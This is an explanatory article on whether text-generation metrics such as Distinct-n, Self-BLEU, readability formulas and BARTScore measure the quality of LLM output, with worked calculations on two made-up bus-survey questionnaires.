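# Whether Distinct-n, Self-BLEU, readability scores and BARTScore measure the quality of LLM-generated text

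## What are these scores, and what would show that they measure quality?

An automatic metric turns a text into a number without anyone having to read it. Researchers who study large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, use these metrics constantly because one experiment can produce thousands of texts. These studies often use four kinds of score that are quick to compute: Distinct-n, Self-BLEU, readability formulas and BARTScore.

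Distinct-n and Self-BLEU both measure repetition using n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. For example, "the bus fares" contains two bigrams, "the bus" and "bus fares". Distinct-n is the number of different n-grams in a set of texts divided by the total number of n-grams. BLEU, which comes from machine translation, measures how many of a text's n-grams also occur in one or more comparison texts. Self-BLEU is the average BLEU score when each text in a set is compared with the others, so a high value means the set is repetitive. Readability formulas estimate how hard a text is to read, often as a US school grade, from counts such as words per sentence and syllables per word. BARTScore is the average log-probability that the language model BART assigns to the words of one text when given another text as input. Roughly, the score is higher when the words are easier to predict from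 the input.

The appeal of these scores is mostly practical. Three of the four need little more than a program that counts words or syllables, and BARTScore needs one trained model. The same text gets the same score every time. Human ratings are more convincing, as Ito, van Deemter and Suzuki (2025) observe in *Reference-free Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, but they are expensive. References, the human-written texts that many metrics use for comparison, are also expensive, and a task may need several because people can put the same information in many ways. Distinct-n, Self-BLEU and readability formulas don't need references. *Small, Private Language Models as Teammates for Educational Assessment Design* (2026), a study of LLM-written exam questions, includes readability formulas among its "objective, reproducible" measures so as not to depend entirely on subjective ratings.

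*What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) analysed 3,334 papers on text generation from four conferences between 2020 and 2025. About 95% used automatic metrics. The share with human evaluation fell from 51% to 43% over the period, while the share using LLM judges (language models prompted to rate or compare texts) rose from under 1% before 2023 to 46% in 2025. In 50 papers that the team also checked by hand, only 21–36% of the mentions of a metric specified which quality it was supposed to measure.

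### Which quality?

People use the word "quality" for many different things. In *Twenty Years of Confusion in Human Evaluation*, Howcroft, Belz and colleagues (2020) reviewed 165 papers in which people had evaluated generated text and found 204 names for the qualities being assessed. When they grouped these names by what the evaluators seemed to be assessing, 71 distinct qualities remained. For 279 of the 478 individual evaluations, the papers did not define the quality being assessed.

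Papers can use the same word for different qualities. *The QCET Taxonomy of Standard Quality Criterion Names and Definitions* (Belz, Mille and Thomson, 2025) compares three papers that all report "fluency". One uses the word to mean that the text is grammatical, another uses it to mean that the text is grammatical and logically correct, and the third says only that its raters judged fluency. The taxonomy has 111 entries, but six broad qualities are enough to discuss the four scores.

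| Quality | The question behind it | What one has to look at |
|---|---|---|
| Fluency | Does the text read smoothly? | One text |
| Ease of reading | How little reading skill does it demand? | One text |
| Relevance | Does it deal with what the prompt asked for? | One text and its prompt |
| Correctness | Is it free of errors of fact, logic or task? | One text, often with its prompt or the facts |
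| Variety | How much do the texts differ? | A set of texts, or the parts of a long one |
| Fitness for purpose | Does it do its job for the people who use it? | The text or set in use |

A text can have one of these qualities and lack another. Belz and colleagues note that a string of very short sentences, all built the same way, does well on ease of reading but badly on fluency. A sentence can be grammatical and make no sense. A question about parking can be short, smooth and simple but not belong in a survey about buses.

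Variety differs from qualities such as correctness, partly because whether more of it is better, other things being equal, depends on the job. A collection of story ideas probably needs variety, while a set of safety warnings may be better without it. Belz and colleagues therefore class diversity as a "feature", along with length and formality, and separate it from qualities where more is always better. They also distinguish form diversity (variety in wording) from content diversity (variety in what the texts say). For example, ten questions can use different vocabularies and still all be about the price of a ticket.

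Variety is also mainly a property of sets of texts. A single short question cannot be diverse in any useful sense. *Exploring Precision and Recall to assess the quality and diversity of LLMs* (Le Bronnec, Verine and colleagues, 2024) points out that people usually rate texts one at a time or in pairs, so they never assess diversity. Even careful ratings of single texts can't show whether a score measures the variety of a set, so checking a diversity score against human opinion requires raters to see the whole set.

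Fitness for purpose is the hardest aspect of quality to assess because it depends on people and circumstances outside the text. For questionnaires, Duke University's *Tipsheet* (2020) on question wording describes a perfect survey as one in which every question measures only the concept it was meant to measure, and all respondents understand it in the same way and are able and willing to answer accurately. According to the tip sheet, no real survey achieves this. It is still the purpose of the questions, and a count of words or syllables measures very little of it directly.

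In practice, researchers use one quality of a text, or something countable that reflects it, as a substitute for another. *Prompting Strategies for Language Model-Based Item Generation in K-12 Education* (2025) uses the score from a readability formula, divided by 100, as its measure of how readable multiple-choice test questions are. For fluency, it uses perplexity, a measure of how unexpected the words are to a language model (here the old GPT-2). Such substitutions may be reasonable, and researchers can test whether they are.

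### How researchers test a metric

Researchers call such a test meta-evaluation. According to *A Dual-Perspective NLG Meta-Evaluation Framework with Automatic Benchmark and Better Interpretability* (2025), they typically have several people rate each text, often from 1 to 5, combine the ratings into one number per text, and calculate how closely the metric's scores agree with the combined ratings.

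The usual measure of agreement is a correlation, which runs from −1 through 0 (no relation) to 1. Pearson's correlation measures how closely a plot of metric scores against human ratings follows a straight line. Spearman's correlation first replaces every number with its rank, so it is 1 whenever the metric and the people put the texts in the same order, even if the gaps between scores differ. Pairwise accuracy is simpler. It is the share of all pairs of texts that the metric and the people put in the same order. If there are no ties, Kendall's correlation equals twice the pairwise accuracy minus one, so a metric that gets half of the pairs right scores 0.

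A correlation also depends on what one correlates. *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?* (2026) sets out the two main options. Suppose m generators each write a text for n prompts. For system-level agreement, one averages each generator's scores over all the prompts and then correlates the m averages:

r_system = C(average metric scores, average human ratings)

Here C is whichever correlation one prefers. For item-level agreement (many papers say "sample-level"), one takes each prompt separately, correlates the scores of the m texts written for it, and averages the n results:

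r_item = (1/n) × Σ C(metric scores on prompt i, human ratings on prompt i)

Some researchers instead pool all n × m texts and calculate a single correlation. *Direct-Scoring NLG Evaluators Can Use Pairwise Comparisons Too* (2025) lists this option separately as "summary-level". The names vary, so readers may need to check which calculation a paper used.

The difference is not a technicality. Here is a made-up case with two generators, X and Y, and three prompts:

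| Prompt | People on X | People on Y | Metric on X | Metric on Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Average | 3.67 | 3.33 | 0.57 | 0.47 |

On average, people prefer X and the metric is higher for X, so system-level agreement is perfect. But in every row, which is one prompt, the metric is higher for the text that people liked less, so item-level agreement is as bad as it can be. The metric might be good enough for deciding which generator to buy, but someone who used it to throw out the worst questionnaires in a batch would throw out the wrong ones.

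System-level figures also often rest on very few systems. In *Revisiting Metric Reliability for Fine-grained Evaluation of Machine Translation and Summarization* (2025), a study of Indian languages, BARTScore has a system-level Kendall correlation of 1.00 for translation and 0.33 for summarization. Every system-level correlation the study reports for a single task is 1.00, 0.33 or −0.33, as one would expect if it compared three systems. With three systems, a single pair in the wrong order lowers the correlation from 1.00 to 0.33, and a metric that ordered the systems at random would get 1.00 one time in six.

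How well a metric measures quality also depends on how good the texts are and what kind they are. *The Illusion of a Perfect Metric* (Oliva, Correia and colleagues, 2025) reports an earlier finding that word-overlap metrics could identify poor systems but struggled to separate middling from good ones. It also lists how each metric was originally validated: BLEU on machine translation, with system-level Pearson correlations, and BARTScore on summarization, translation and data-to-text generation, with Spearman and Kendall correlations. Neither set of tasks includes questionnaires, so a good correlation on translated news is only weak evidence that a metric will work on survey questions.

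Besides measuring correlation, researchers can damage a text on purpose and see whether the right score falls. For example, if they double a word in the survey question "How satisfied are you with the bus fares?" ("with the the bus fares"), a fluency score should fall and a relevance score should stay about the same. If they change "bus fares" to "parking fees" in a survey about buses, the relevance score should fall and the fluency score should stay about the same. *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* (2024) applies this method to LLM judges. The study starts with high-quality texts, so that the damage is plain, and has people confirm which qualities each kind of damage affects. Researchers using this method know what changed, but they can test only the kinds of damage they think to try.

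All these tests rely on the idea of validity, the degree to which a score measures what people take it to measure. *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026) defines two parts of validity that are useful here. One is convergent validity, which means that measures of the same thing correlate. For example, there is convergent evidence for a readability formula if it ranks ten leaflets by difficulty in much the same order as adults who have read them. Comparing a metric with human ratings also tests convergent validity, as *Evaluating Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (2023) notes.

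Discriminant validity means that measures of different things do not correlate strongly. Suppose a variety score counts distinct words, and a writer spells the same word "fares", "fairs" and "fars". The program counts three words instead of one, which raises the score. If the score correlated about as strongly with the number of typing errors as with human ratings of variety, nobody could tell which of the two it measured, even if its correlation with the ratings was respectable. Papers report this second kind of check far less often than they should, given that good qualities tend to occur together in a text.

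Human ratings can fail the same check. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) examines 1,700 news summaries by 17 models, which three experts had rated for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. Different experts' ratings of the same quality correlated at 0.40 to 0.81, with fluency the weakest. But each expert's coherence ratings correlated with their own relevance ratings at 0.65 to 0.71, nearly as high as the correlation between different experts' coherence ratings (0.69 to 0.81). The experts may not have clearly distinguished coherence from relevance.

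That is one reason to look hard at the raters before blaming or praising a metric. Another is arithmetic. Reliability is the share of the variation in a set of scores that comes from real differences rather than from noise, such as a tired rater or a vague instruction. Xiao and colleagues point out that noise puts a ceiling on any correlation:

highest possible correlation = √(reliability of the metric × reliability of the ratings)

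If half of the variation in the ratings is noise, even a perfect metric cannot be expected to have a correlation with them above √0.5, or about 0.71. So a low correlation may mean that the metric is bad, or that the raters disagreed about what they were rating.

Raters can disagree a great deal. In *Performance of a domain-specific large language model in answering patient questions* (2026), ten psychiatrists rated LLM answers to patients' questions, and their agreement was W = 0.110 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). This was statistically significant, which shows only that the agreement was not zero. A readability formula clearly separated the models in the same study, but a formula always gives the same text the same score, and this one measured something easier to assess than what the psychiatrists rated. The clearer separation therefore does not show that the formula did better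 than the psychiatrists.

### Two questionnaires about a bus service

These problems are easier to see in short texts. Here are two made-up questionnaires with three items each. An item is one question and any answer options it has.

| Set A | Set B |
|---|---|
| How satisfied are you with the bus fares? | Do you agree that fares are unfairly high? |
| How satisfied are you with the bus routes? | Would you say tickets cost too much? |
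| How satisfied are you with the bus drivers? | Is riding the bus cheap and pleasant? |

Each question in Set A asks about one thing, the three cover different parts of the service, and none suggests that fares, routes or drivers are bad. The set is dull and incomplete (it omits punctuality, for example), but its repeated wording is useful. If riders are happier with the drivers than with the routes, the difference is unlikely to come from how the questions were worded. The General Medical Council's *Survey design* guidelines for questionnaires in medical training include consistency of phrasing among the main things to consider.

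Set B has livelier wording, but every question has a fault. "Do you agree that fares are unfairly high?" is a leading question because it supplies the verdict, "unfairly", and invites the rider to agree. Bell (2018) warns in *Methods 101*, a guide from the Pew Research Center, that leading questions can skew survey results. A transport company that asked this question couldn't tell how far the answers reflected riders' views of its fares and how far they reflected people's readiness to say yes.

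"Would you say tickets cost too much?" is a reasonable question on its own, but it mostly repeats the earlier question about unfairly high fares. Survey designers sometimes repeat a question on purpose to check whether people answer consistently, but in a set of three, the repeat uses up a third of the questionnaire while routes and drivers go unmentioned. The two questions have similar content but different wording, and the redundancy can only be found by comparing them.

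Survey researchers call a question like "Is riding the bus cheap and pleasant?" double-barreled because it asks two things at once. A rider who finds the bus cheap but filthy has no good answer, and a "no" could mean expensive, unpleasant or both. Pew Research Center guidance gives a realistic example about confidence in President Obama to handle "domestic and foreign policy", and recommends splitting it into two questions. The Australian Bureau of Statistics' *General forms design principles* mentions the words "and" and "or" as a warning sign, though many harmless questions also contain them.

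Such faults also occur in real questionnaire items. In *Exploring LLMs for Automated Generation and Adaptation of Questionnaires* (2025), people who compared items complained that some of the ones an LLM had pre-tested were slightly leading, asked about two things at once, or required too high a reading age. A readability formula is at least designed to detect the last of these faults. To notice the other two, someone has to work out what the question means and what an honest answer would be.

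## How are Distinct-n and Self-BLEU computed, and what changes them?

Both scores are calculated from counts, and the two bus questionnaires are short enough to count by hand. The counts below ignore capitalization and punctuation except where noted.

### Distinct-n

The formula for Distinct-n is:

Distinct-n = number of different n-grams / total number of n-grams

Set A has 24 words. Seven words ("how satisfied are you with the bus") appear in all three questions, and each question adds one word of its own. That makes 10 different words, so Distinct-1 is 10/24, or 0.42. Set B has 22 words and only "you" appears twice, so its Distinct-1 is 21/22, or 0.95. Distinct-2, which uses bigrams, is 9/21, or 0.43, for Set A and 19/19, or 1.00, for Set B.

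The one-word version of Distinct-n is much older than neural text generation. Linguists call it the type-token ratio, the number of different words (types) divided by the total number of words (tokens), and use it to describe how rich someone's vocabulary is. *Evaluation of Text Generation* (2020), a survey of metrics, treats n-gram repetition as a more general form of this ratio.

*A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models* (Li, Galley and colleagues, 2015) introduced Distinct-n to measure how varied a chatbot's replies were. Chatbots at the time answered almost any message with a safe phrase. On film dialogue, four stock replies, including "I don't know" and "Oh my god", made up 32% of standard models' output. The team changed the selection rule to favour replies specific to the message, and used Distinct-n to show that the replies had become more varied. On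 Twitter conversations, distinct-2 rose from 0.107 for the baseline to 0.270 for one of the new methods.

The score suits that purpose because a model that repeats the same few phrases gets a low ratio. But human judges preferred the new method's replies to those of two older systems built on translation software, which had even higher distinct-2 scores (0.351 and 0.358). Li and colleagues also tried adding another technique for increasing diversity, but it made only the words more varied, not the meanings, as when "I haven't a clue" replaces "I don't know".

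The calculation varies from paper to paper. Li and colleagues divided the number of different bigrams by the number of words, not by the number of bigrams. This gives Set A 9/24 = 0.38 and Set B 19/22 = 0.86, even though Set B repeats no bigram. Some programs join the texts into one string first, which creates bigrams across the joins, such as "fares how", and raises Set A's score from 0.43 to 0.48. *PBBQ* (2025), a Persian dataset for testing bias in LLMs, reports a type-token ratio after removing stop words, very common words such as "the" and "are". Removing them from Set A leaves nine words, five of them different, and raises the ratio from 0.42 to 0.56.

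Distinct-n also depends on how many texts are counted together. Li and colleagues pooled the replies to a whole test set of about 2,100 Twitter conversations, and their distinct-1 scores ranged from 0.023 to 0.101. In *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026) generated eight replies to each conversation, scored each group of eight separately and averaged the results. Their distinct-1 scores on Reddit conversations ranged from 0.48 to 0.68. The newer models may well be more varied, but much of the gap probably comes from the size of the pool, because a word like "the" appears many times in two thousand replies but counts as only one distinct word.

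### Why longer text scores lower

Suppose the bus company keeps adding questions to Set A in the same form: "How satisfied are you with the bus seats?", "How satisfied are you with the bus stops?" and so on. Each question adds eight words, of which one is new. With k questions, Distinct-1 is (7 + k)/8k:

| Questions | Different words | Total words | Distinct-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8 | 1.00 |
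| 2 | 9 | 16 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 10 | 24 | 0.42 |
| 10 | 17 | 80 | 0.21 |
| 50 | 57 | 400 | 0.14 |

A fifty-question survey scores only a quarter as high as a two-question one, even though it covers far more material and its fiftieth question is no more repetitive than its second.

The same thing happens less regularly in ordinary prose. The first time a word appears, it adds one to both the top and the bottom of the fraction, but each repeat adds one only to the bottom. As a text gets longer, more of its words have already appeared, so the ratio tends to fall. Liu, Sabour and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric*, trace the problem to 1940s research on children's speech, in which the ratio fell as a child spoke more.

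To isolate the effect of sentence length, the researchers drew sets of 2,000 sentences at each of several lengths, some from film subtitles and some from an artificial word distribution. In both cases, Distinct-1 fell sharply as sentences got longer. The artificial distribution was the same at every length, so only length can explain the fall there. Developers can therefore make a model look more diverse just by changing a setting so that it writes shorter replies.

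### Adjusting for length

Liu and colleagues proposed a correction, Expectation-Adjusted Distinct (EAD). It divides the number of different words, N, by the number expected in a text of that length, rather than by the total number of words, C.

To work out that expectation, imagine drawing C words at random from a vocabulary of V words, all equally likely. The chance that one draw misses a particular word, say "fares", is (V − 1)/V. The chance that all C draws miss it is ((V − 1)/V)^C, so the chance that "fares" turns up at least once is 1 − ((V − 1)/V)^C. Adding up this chance over all V words gives the expected number of different words, and therefore:

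EAD = N / (V[1 − ((V − 1)/V)^C])

Words in real text are not equally likely. A more realistic expectation would need the probability that each word never appears in a text, which is hard to calculate, so Liu and colleagues use the equal-chance case as an upper bound and assume that real text behaves roughly in proportion to it. This worked well on large collections such as film subtitles, but on Twitter data even the adjusted score fell as texts got longer. They advise checking how the score behaves on the training data before using it.

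They tested the correction on ten dialogue systems. Crowdworkers saw groups of 15 replies from each system and scored how diverse each group was. Here are the system-level correlations with those ratings:

| Test data | Correlation | Distinct-1 | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| DailyDialog (everyday conversations) | Pearson | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| DailyDialog | Spearman | 0.42 | 0.62 |
| DailyDialog | Kendall | 0.27 | 0.47 |
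| OpenSubtitles (film dialogue) | Pearson | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| OpenSubtitles | Spearman | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| OpenSubtitles | Kendall | 0.51 | 0.56 |

The adjusted score does better in every row, but only the rank correlations on DailyDialog improve much. For example, two systems on DailyDialog both had a Distinct-1 of 2.35 (the paper appears to report percentages), but one wrote longer replies, averaging 9.9 words against 8.7. The adjusted score put the system with longer replies ahead, 5.23 to 4.80, and so did the raters. However, both versions of the score ranked another system eighth of the ten, while people ranked it third.

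With only ten systems, these correlations are imprecise, and even the 0.62 is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The instructions also favoured the adjusted score, because they defined diversity as the use of many different words and asked raters to allow for the difficulty of adding new words in longer sentences. The test therefore concerns variety of wording, corrected for length, and doesn't show whether people would see the same variety in the replies' meaning.

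The correction barely changes the score of a short questionnaire. Liu and colleagues recommend using the same vocabulary size for all comparisons, such as 30,522, the size of the language model BERT's vocabulary. With V = 30,522 and C = 24, the expected number of different words is 23.99. Set A's score is then 10/23.99 instead of 10/24, and both round to 0.42. Even for a 500-word questionnaire, the score rises by less than 1%. But in the DailyDialog test, where each system wrote thousands of replies, the correction roughly doubled the scores.

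This happens because the formula accounts only for words that repeat by chance, which is rare when 24 words are drawn from 30,522. The three questions in Set A share words because each is the same question about a different part of the service. Distinct-1 falls from 1.00 to 0.42 over those three questions, and the adjusted score falls by the same amount. A much smaller vocabulary wouldn't solve the problem. With V = 50, Set A's score rises to 0.52, but Set B's is 1.17, which is hard to interpret as a share.

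### Self-BLEU

Self-BLEU builds on BLEU, which Kishore Papineni and colleagues proposed in 2002. The usual version, BLEU-4, first calculates four precisions, which are the shares of a text's single words, bigrams, trigrams and four-word sequences that also occur in the comparison texts. A repeated n-gram counts as a match only as many times as it occurs in the comparison text that contains it most often. Without this limit, the translation "the the the" could get a perfect single-word precision.

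Take the first question in Set A, "How satisfied are you with the bus fares?", with the other two as comparison texts. Only "fares" is missing from them, so seven of the eight words match. So do six of the seven bigrams, five of the six trigrams and four of the five four-word sequences. BLEU combines the four precisions with a geometric mean, which means multiplying them and taking the fourth root:

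(7/8 × 6/7 × 5/6 × 4/5)^(1/4) = (1/2)^(1/4) = 0.84

There is one more ingredient. A very short text can have perfect precision just by leaving out anything that might not match. BLEU therefore includes a brevity penalty, which is 1 unless the text is shorter than the comparison text closest to it in length. If the text has c words and that comparison text has r, the penalty is e^(1 − r/c). The full formula is:

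BLEU-4 = brevity penalty × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

The questions in Set A are all eight words long, so the penalty is 1 and the score stays at 0.84. If someone adds "How satisfied are you?" to the set, all of its n-grams occur in the other questions, so its precisions are all 1. But it is only half as long as the others, so the penalty is e^(−1) and its score is 0.37. A low score makes sense for a translation that leaves out half the content, but it is odd in a measure of repetition, because the new question contains nothing new and still scores less than half as high as the others.

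Nguyen (2021), in *Language Model Evaluation in Open-ended Text Generation*, writes Self-BLEU, the average of these scores over the set, as:

Self-BLEU(S) = (1/|S|) × Σ BLEU(text, all the other texts in S)

By symmetry, all three questions in Set A score 0.84, and so does the set. In Set B, the only word that two questions share is "you", and no bigram occurs in more than one question, so the bigram, trigram and 4-gram precisions are zero for every question. A single zero makes the product of the precisions zero, so Self-BLEU-4 for Set B is 0.

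Zhu, Lu and colleagues (2018) introduced Self-BLEU in *Texygen*, a platform for comparing text generators. Many of those generators were generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network produces sentences and a second learns to distinguish them from real ones. GANs are prone to mode collapse, producing the same sentence, or a few very similar ones, repeatedly. Ordinary BLEU, which compares the output with human text, can't detect this. *Generative Adversarial Networks for text using word2vec intermediaries* (2019) points out that a model that kept repeating one sentence from its training text would score 100%. It would also score 100% on Self-BLEU, where a high score means the outputs are too similar to each other.

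### What moves Self-BLEU

The choice of n matters a lot. Zhu and colleagues report these Self-BLEU scores for three of their generators:

| Generator | BLEU-2 | BLEU-3 | BLEU-4 | BLEU-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLE (a standard language model) | 0.916 | 0.769 | 0.583 | 0.408 |
| SeqGAN | 0.950 | 0.840 | 0.670 | 0.489 |
| TextGAN | 0.942 | 0.931 | 0.804 | 0.746 |

TextGAN looks slightly more diverse than SeqGAN when Self-BLEU is computed with BLEU-2, but far less diverse with BLEU-5. Short n-grams do little to separate the models because nearly any pair of common words appears somewhere in a large collection. A shared run of five words is more likely to be a stock phrase. A paper that reports Self-BLEU without giving n therefore omits important information.

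Self-BLEU is usually higher for larger sets, because each text has more texts it could match. In a set as small as Set B, one more question can change the score a lot. If the company adds "Do you agree that buses are often late?", the new question shares "do you agree that" with the question about unfairly high fares. Both questions then score 0.37, although the fares question scored 0 before and its wording hasn't changed. Self-BLEU for the set rises from 0 to 0.18.

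Published studies use very different set sizes. Buzzard (2025), in *Understanding the Quality-Diversity Trade-off in Diffusion Language Models*, compares outputs from five random seeds. Kang and colleagues use groups of up to eight replies. The word2vec study uses 1,000 sentences and notes that the original paper is unclear about how many it used. *A Systematic Characterization of Sampling Algorithms for Open-ended Language Generation* (2020) uses 10,000. Scores from sets of such different sizes aren't comparable, even if every other setting is the same.

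*Joint Generator-Ranker Learning for Natural Language Generation* (2022) calculates BLEU for each pair of texts and averages over the pairs, instead of comparing each text with all the others at once. This makes no difference to Set A, where the two comparison questions share the same seven words with the first. In a more varied set, it generally lowers the score, because a text that shares one phrase with a second text and another phrase with a third never has both phrases matched in the same comparison.

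Smoothing avoids these zeros. One common method adds one to the numerator and denominator of the precision for bigrams and longer n-grams, so 0/7 becomes 1/8. This raises Set B's Self-BLEU-4 from 0 to 0.10 and Set A's from 0.84 to 0.86. Without smoothing, a short text that shares no run of four words with any other scores 0, whether it shares half of its vocabulary with them or none. Smoothing can give such texts different scores, but the added ones make up a larger share of the counts when the text is short.

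The score also depends on tokenisation, the rule for splitting text into units. If a program counts each question mark as a word, "fares ?" becomes another bigram that the other questions lack. More of the longer n-grams also contain "fares", and Set A's score falls from 0.84 to 0.75. If the program splits only at spaces, as Kang and colleagues do, "fares?" is a single unit and the score stays at 0.84. *Intent Factored Generation* (2025) uses the tokenizer of the language model Qwen2.5-7B, which can split a word into several pieces, because some of the model's more random outputs contained non-word strings with no spaces between them. It also plots 1 minus Self-BLEU, so that higher values mean more diversity.

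Some differences come from mistakes, or from formulas that are easy to misread. *Self-Adversarial Learning with Comparative Discrimination for Text Generation* (2020) reports that the official code for Self-BLEU loaded the comparison texts only once. After the first evaluation, it compared each new batch of texts with the old batch, instead of comparing the new texts with each other. The 2020 study of sampling algorithms writes the formula as a comparison of the whole set with itself. Code that followed this formula literally would also compare each text with itself, so every text would match perfectly and both bus questionnaires would score 1.00.

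Self-BLEU is slow for large sets because it compares each of n texts with the other n − 1, so doubling the set roughly quadruples the work. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019), a paper on repetitive output from language models, scored only 1,000 of its 5,000 texts, each against the other 4,999, to save computation. Shaib and colleagues (2025), in *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity*, estimated that Self-BLEU and similar pairwise scores would take between 48 and 800 hours for about 50,000 instructions, and left them out for those datasets. For a questionnaire, the computing time is negligible.

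### The flawed questionnaire wins

For Distinct-n, higher means more varied. For Self-BLEU, lower does.

| Calculation | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct-1 | 0.42 | 0.95 |
| Distinct-1, adjusted with V = 30,522 | 0.42 | 0.95 |
| Distinct-2 | 0.43 | 1.00 |
| Distinct-2, divided by number of words | 0.38 | 0.86 |
| Self-BLEU-2 | 0.87 | 0 |
| Self-BLEU-4 | 0.84 | 0 |
| Self-BLEU-4, with add-one smoothing | 0.86 | 0.10 |
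| Self-BLEU-4, counting question marks | 0.75 | 0 |

Set B scores better in every row, usually by a wide margin, even though it contains a leading question, a double-barreled question and two questions about the price of a ticket. None of the settings discussed so far changes which set scores better, because the formulas measure how varied the wording is, and Set B's wording is more varied. This result is not evidence that Set B is the better questionnaire.

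Small edits show that the scores have little to do with the questions' faults. Removing "unfairly" and "and pleasant" from Set B fixes two of its worst problems, the loaded word and the double question. Yet Distinct-1 is still 0.95 after rounding, Distinct-2 is still 1.00 and Self-BLEU-4 is still 0. Replacing "satisfied" with "happy" in the first question of Set A barely changes the meaning and, if anything, makes the answers slightly harder to compare. But all three scores improve, with Distinct-1 rising from 0.42 to 0.46, Distinct-2 rising from 0.43 to 0.52, and Self-BLEU-4 falling from 0.84 to 0.74.

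### How much do diversity scores duplicate one another?

If Distinct-n and Self-BLEU both favour Set B, whether that counts as two pieces of evidence depends on how much the scores overlap. Shaib and colleagues studied this using news summaries by six LLMs, the original articles, and summaries written by people. They compared about ten scores, including two that work rather differently.

The compression ratio is a text's original size divided by its size after compression with gzip, a common program for shrinking files. Gzip replaces a repeated string with a short pointer to its earlier occurrence, so more repetitive text has a higher ratio. A variant replaces each word with its part of speech (noun, verb and so on) before compressing, to detect repeated sentence patterns. The other score, self-repetition, counts for each text how many other texts contain each of its four-word sequences,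 adds up the counts, adds one and takes the logarithm, then averages the results over all texts. It is log(9), or about 2.2, for Set A and 0 for Set B.

Compression ratios largely duplicate the Distinct-n family. Shaib and colleagues compute n-gram diversity by adding up the shares of distinct n-grams for n = 1 to 4. Across the nine sources of text in their CNN/DailyMail results, this score has a rank correlation of −0.98 with the compression ratio, which falls as diversity rises. Compression is also fast, so they see little reason to report the Distinct-n family as well. Self-repetition correlates only moderately with the other scores, and Self-BLEU correlates only weakly with compression. They therefore recommend reporting compression ratios, self-repetition and Self-BLEU together.

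A low correlation can mean that a score adds information or that it hardly varies. On the CNN/DailyMail texts, Self-BLEU runs from 0 to 0.047, and three of the nine sources score 0.000. Mistral and StableBeluga stand out on both this collection of articles and the second one, so the pattern isn't pure noise, but this is a narrow range from which to conclude that Self-BLEU measures something the other scores miss. The study also has no human ratings of diversity, so its correlations can't show whether the scores agree with people's judgments.

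Shaib and colleagues warn mainly about text length, which correlates strongly with all the scores related to the type-token ratio. On the CNN/DailyMail texts, the rank correlation between n-gram diversity and average length is −0.93. The human-written summaries average 52 words and look the most diverse, while those by the model StableLM average 133 words and look the least diverse. They conclude that scores aren't meaningfully comparable when lengths differ, and that researchers should always report length alongside the scores.

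They also cut all the texts to the length of the shortest one for each article, and some differences disappeared. GPT-4 had looked more diverse than another model, FlanT5, with a compression ratio of 2.36 compared with 2.45, but after the cut both were at 2.29. Self-BLEU correlates only weakly with length, but cutting still changed some scores. Mistral and StableBeluga had the two highest, at 0.036 and 0.047, and both dropped to 0. The phrases that each model's summaries shared may have come later in the texts, which fits the researchers' caution that cutting hides repetition near the end.

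Other researchers have adopted this approach in *SPA* (2026), a study of methods for teaching language models new facts by training them on rewritten articles. It reports compression ratios, self-repetition and Self-BLEU for 105 rewritings of each article, after dropping texts with fewer than 100 words and cutting the rest to 100. It describes a *lower* compression ratio as a sign of more repetition, the reverse of the formula above, so readers need to check how each paper defines the ratio.

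Cutting to equal length works badly for survey questions. The shortest questions in the two bus sets have seven words. Cutting every question to that length turns all three in Set A into "how satisfied are you with the bus", because they differed only in the eighth word, and Self-BLEU rises to 1.00. Compression is also a problem for very short texts, because gzip adds about 18 bytes of overhead to every file and the whole of Set A is only about 125 characters long.

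Kang and colleagues report both Distinct-n and Self-BLEU, alongside measures based on meaning, in their 2026 study of how well LLMs imitate human users. The overlap between the two scores is very different from that in the news summaries. Distinct-2 and Self-BLEU put the 15 systems tested on Reddit conversations in almost the same order of diversity, with a rank correlation of −0.97.

The likely explanation is the kind of texts being compared. Kang and colleagues compare several Reddit replies to the same conversation, which share phrases often enough for Self-BLEU to vary from 0.009 to 0.314. Summaries of unrelated news articles rarely share four words in a row. Questions in one survey are probably closer to the Reddit replies, since they are brief and about one subject, so Distinct-2 and Self-BLEU probably provide much the same information about a generated questionnaire.

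In the 2026 study, Kang and colleagues remove exact duplicates within each group before scoring, which could easily mislead someone who copied their method. If a model gave the same reply seven times and a different one once, only two replies would remain, and the group could look very diverse. Neither score would reflect much of this repetition, even though it is the most extreme kind and Self-BLEU was invented to detect it.

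In one case, the study also found more varied wording alongside less varied meaning. On conversations between people and chatbots from the WildChat collection, the version of Mistral-24B trained to follow instructions had more varied wording than the original version by both measures, with a Distinct-2 of 0.93 against 0.89 and a Self-BLEU of 0.06 against 0.09. But its Vendi score, which estimates how many different meanings a group of replies contains, was lower, at 5.54 against 5.98.

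## Do diversity scores agree with people about what is diverse?

Set B scores as more diverse on Distinct-n and Self-BLEU, but people comparing the two bus questionnaires might well call Set A more varied because it covers more subjects. Researchers have tested how well the scores match such judgments on dialogue replies, story endings and other short texts. The main tests don't include questionnaires, but many of their texts are, like survey questions, single sentences on one subject.

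### Ratings of chatbot replies

In *Investigating Evaluation of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems With Human Generated Multiple References*, Gupta, Mehri and colleagues (2019) collected groups of replies, usually five per group, from several dialogue systems responding to 100 everyday conversations. For each group, three crowdworkers marked the replies that suited the conversation, then scored the group's diversity by how different the replies were in meaning.

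The team compared these ratings with Distinct-n, with Self-BLEU and with recall, which uses several human-written replies as references:

recall = (1/M) × Σ (highest similarity between reference j and any generated reply)

Here M is the number of references, and the similarity can be computed with BLEU or another measure. Suppose an expert's bus survey has questions about fares, punctuality and safety. Recall is high only if the generated survey has a question close to each of the three. A second question about fares adds little to recall, even if it is worded differently.

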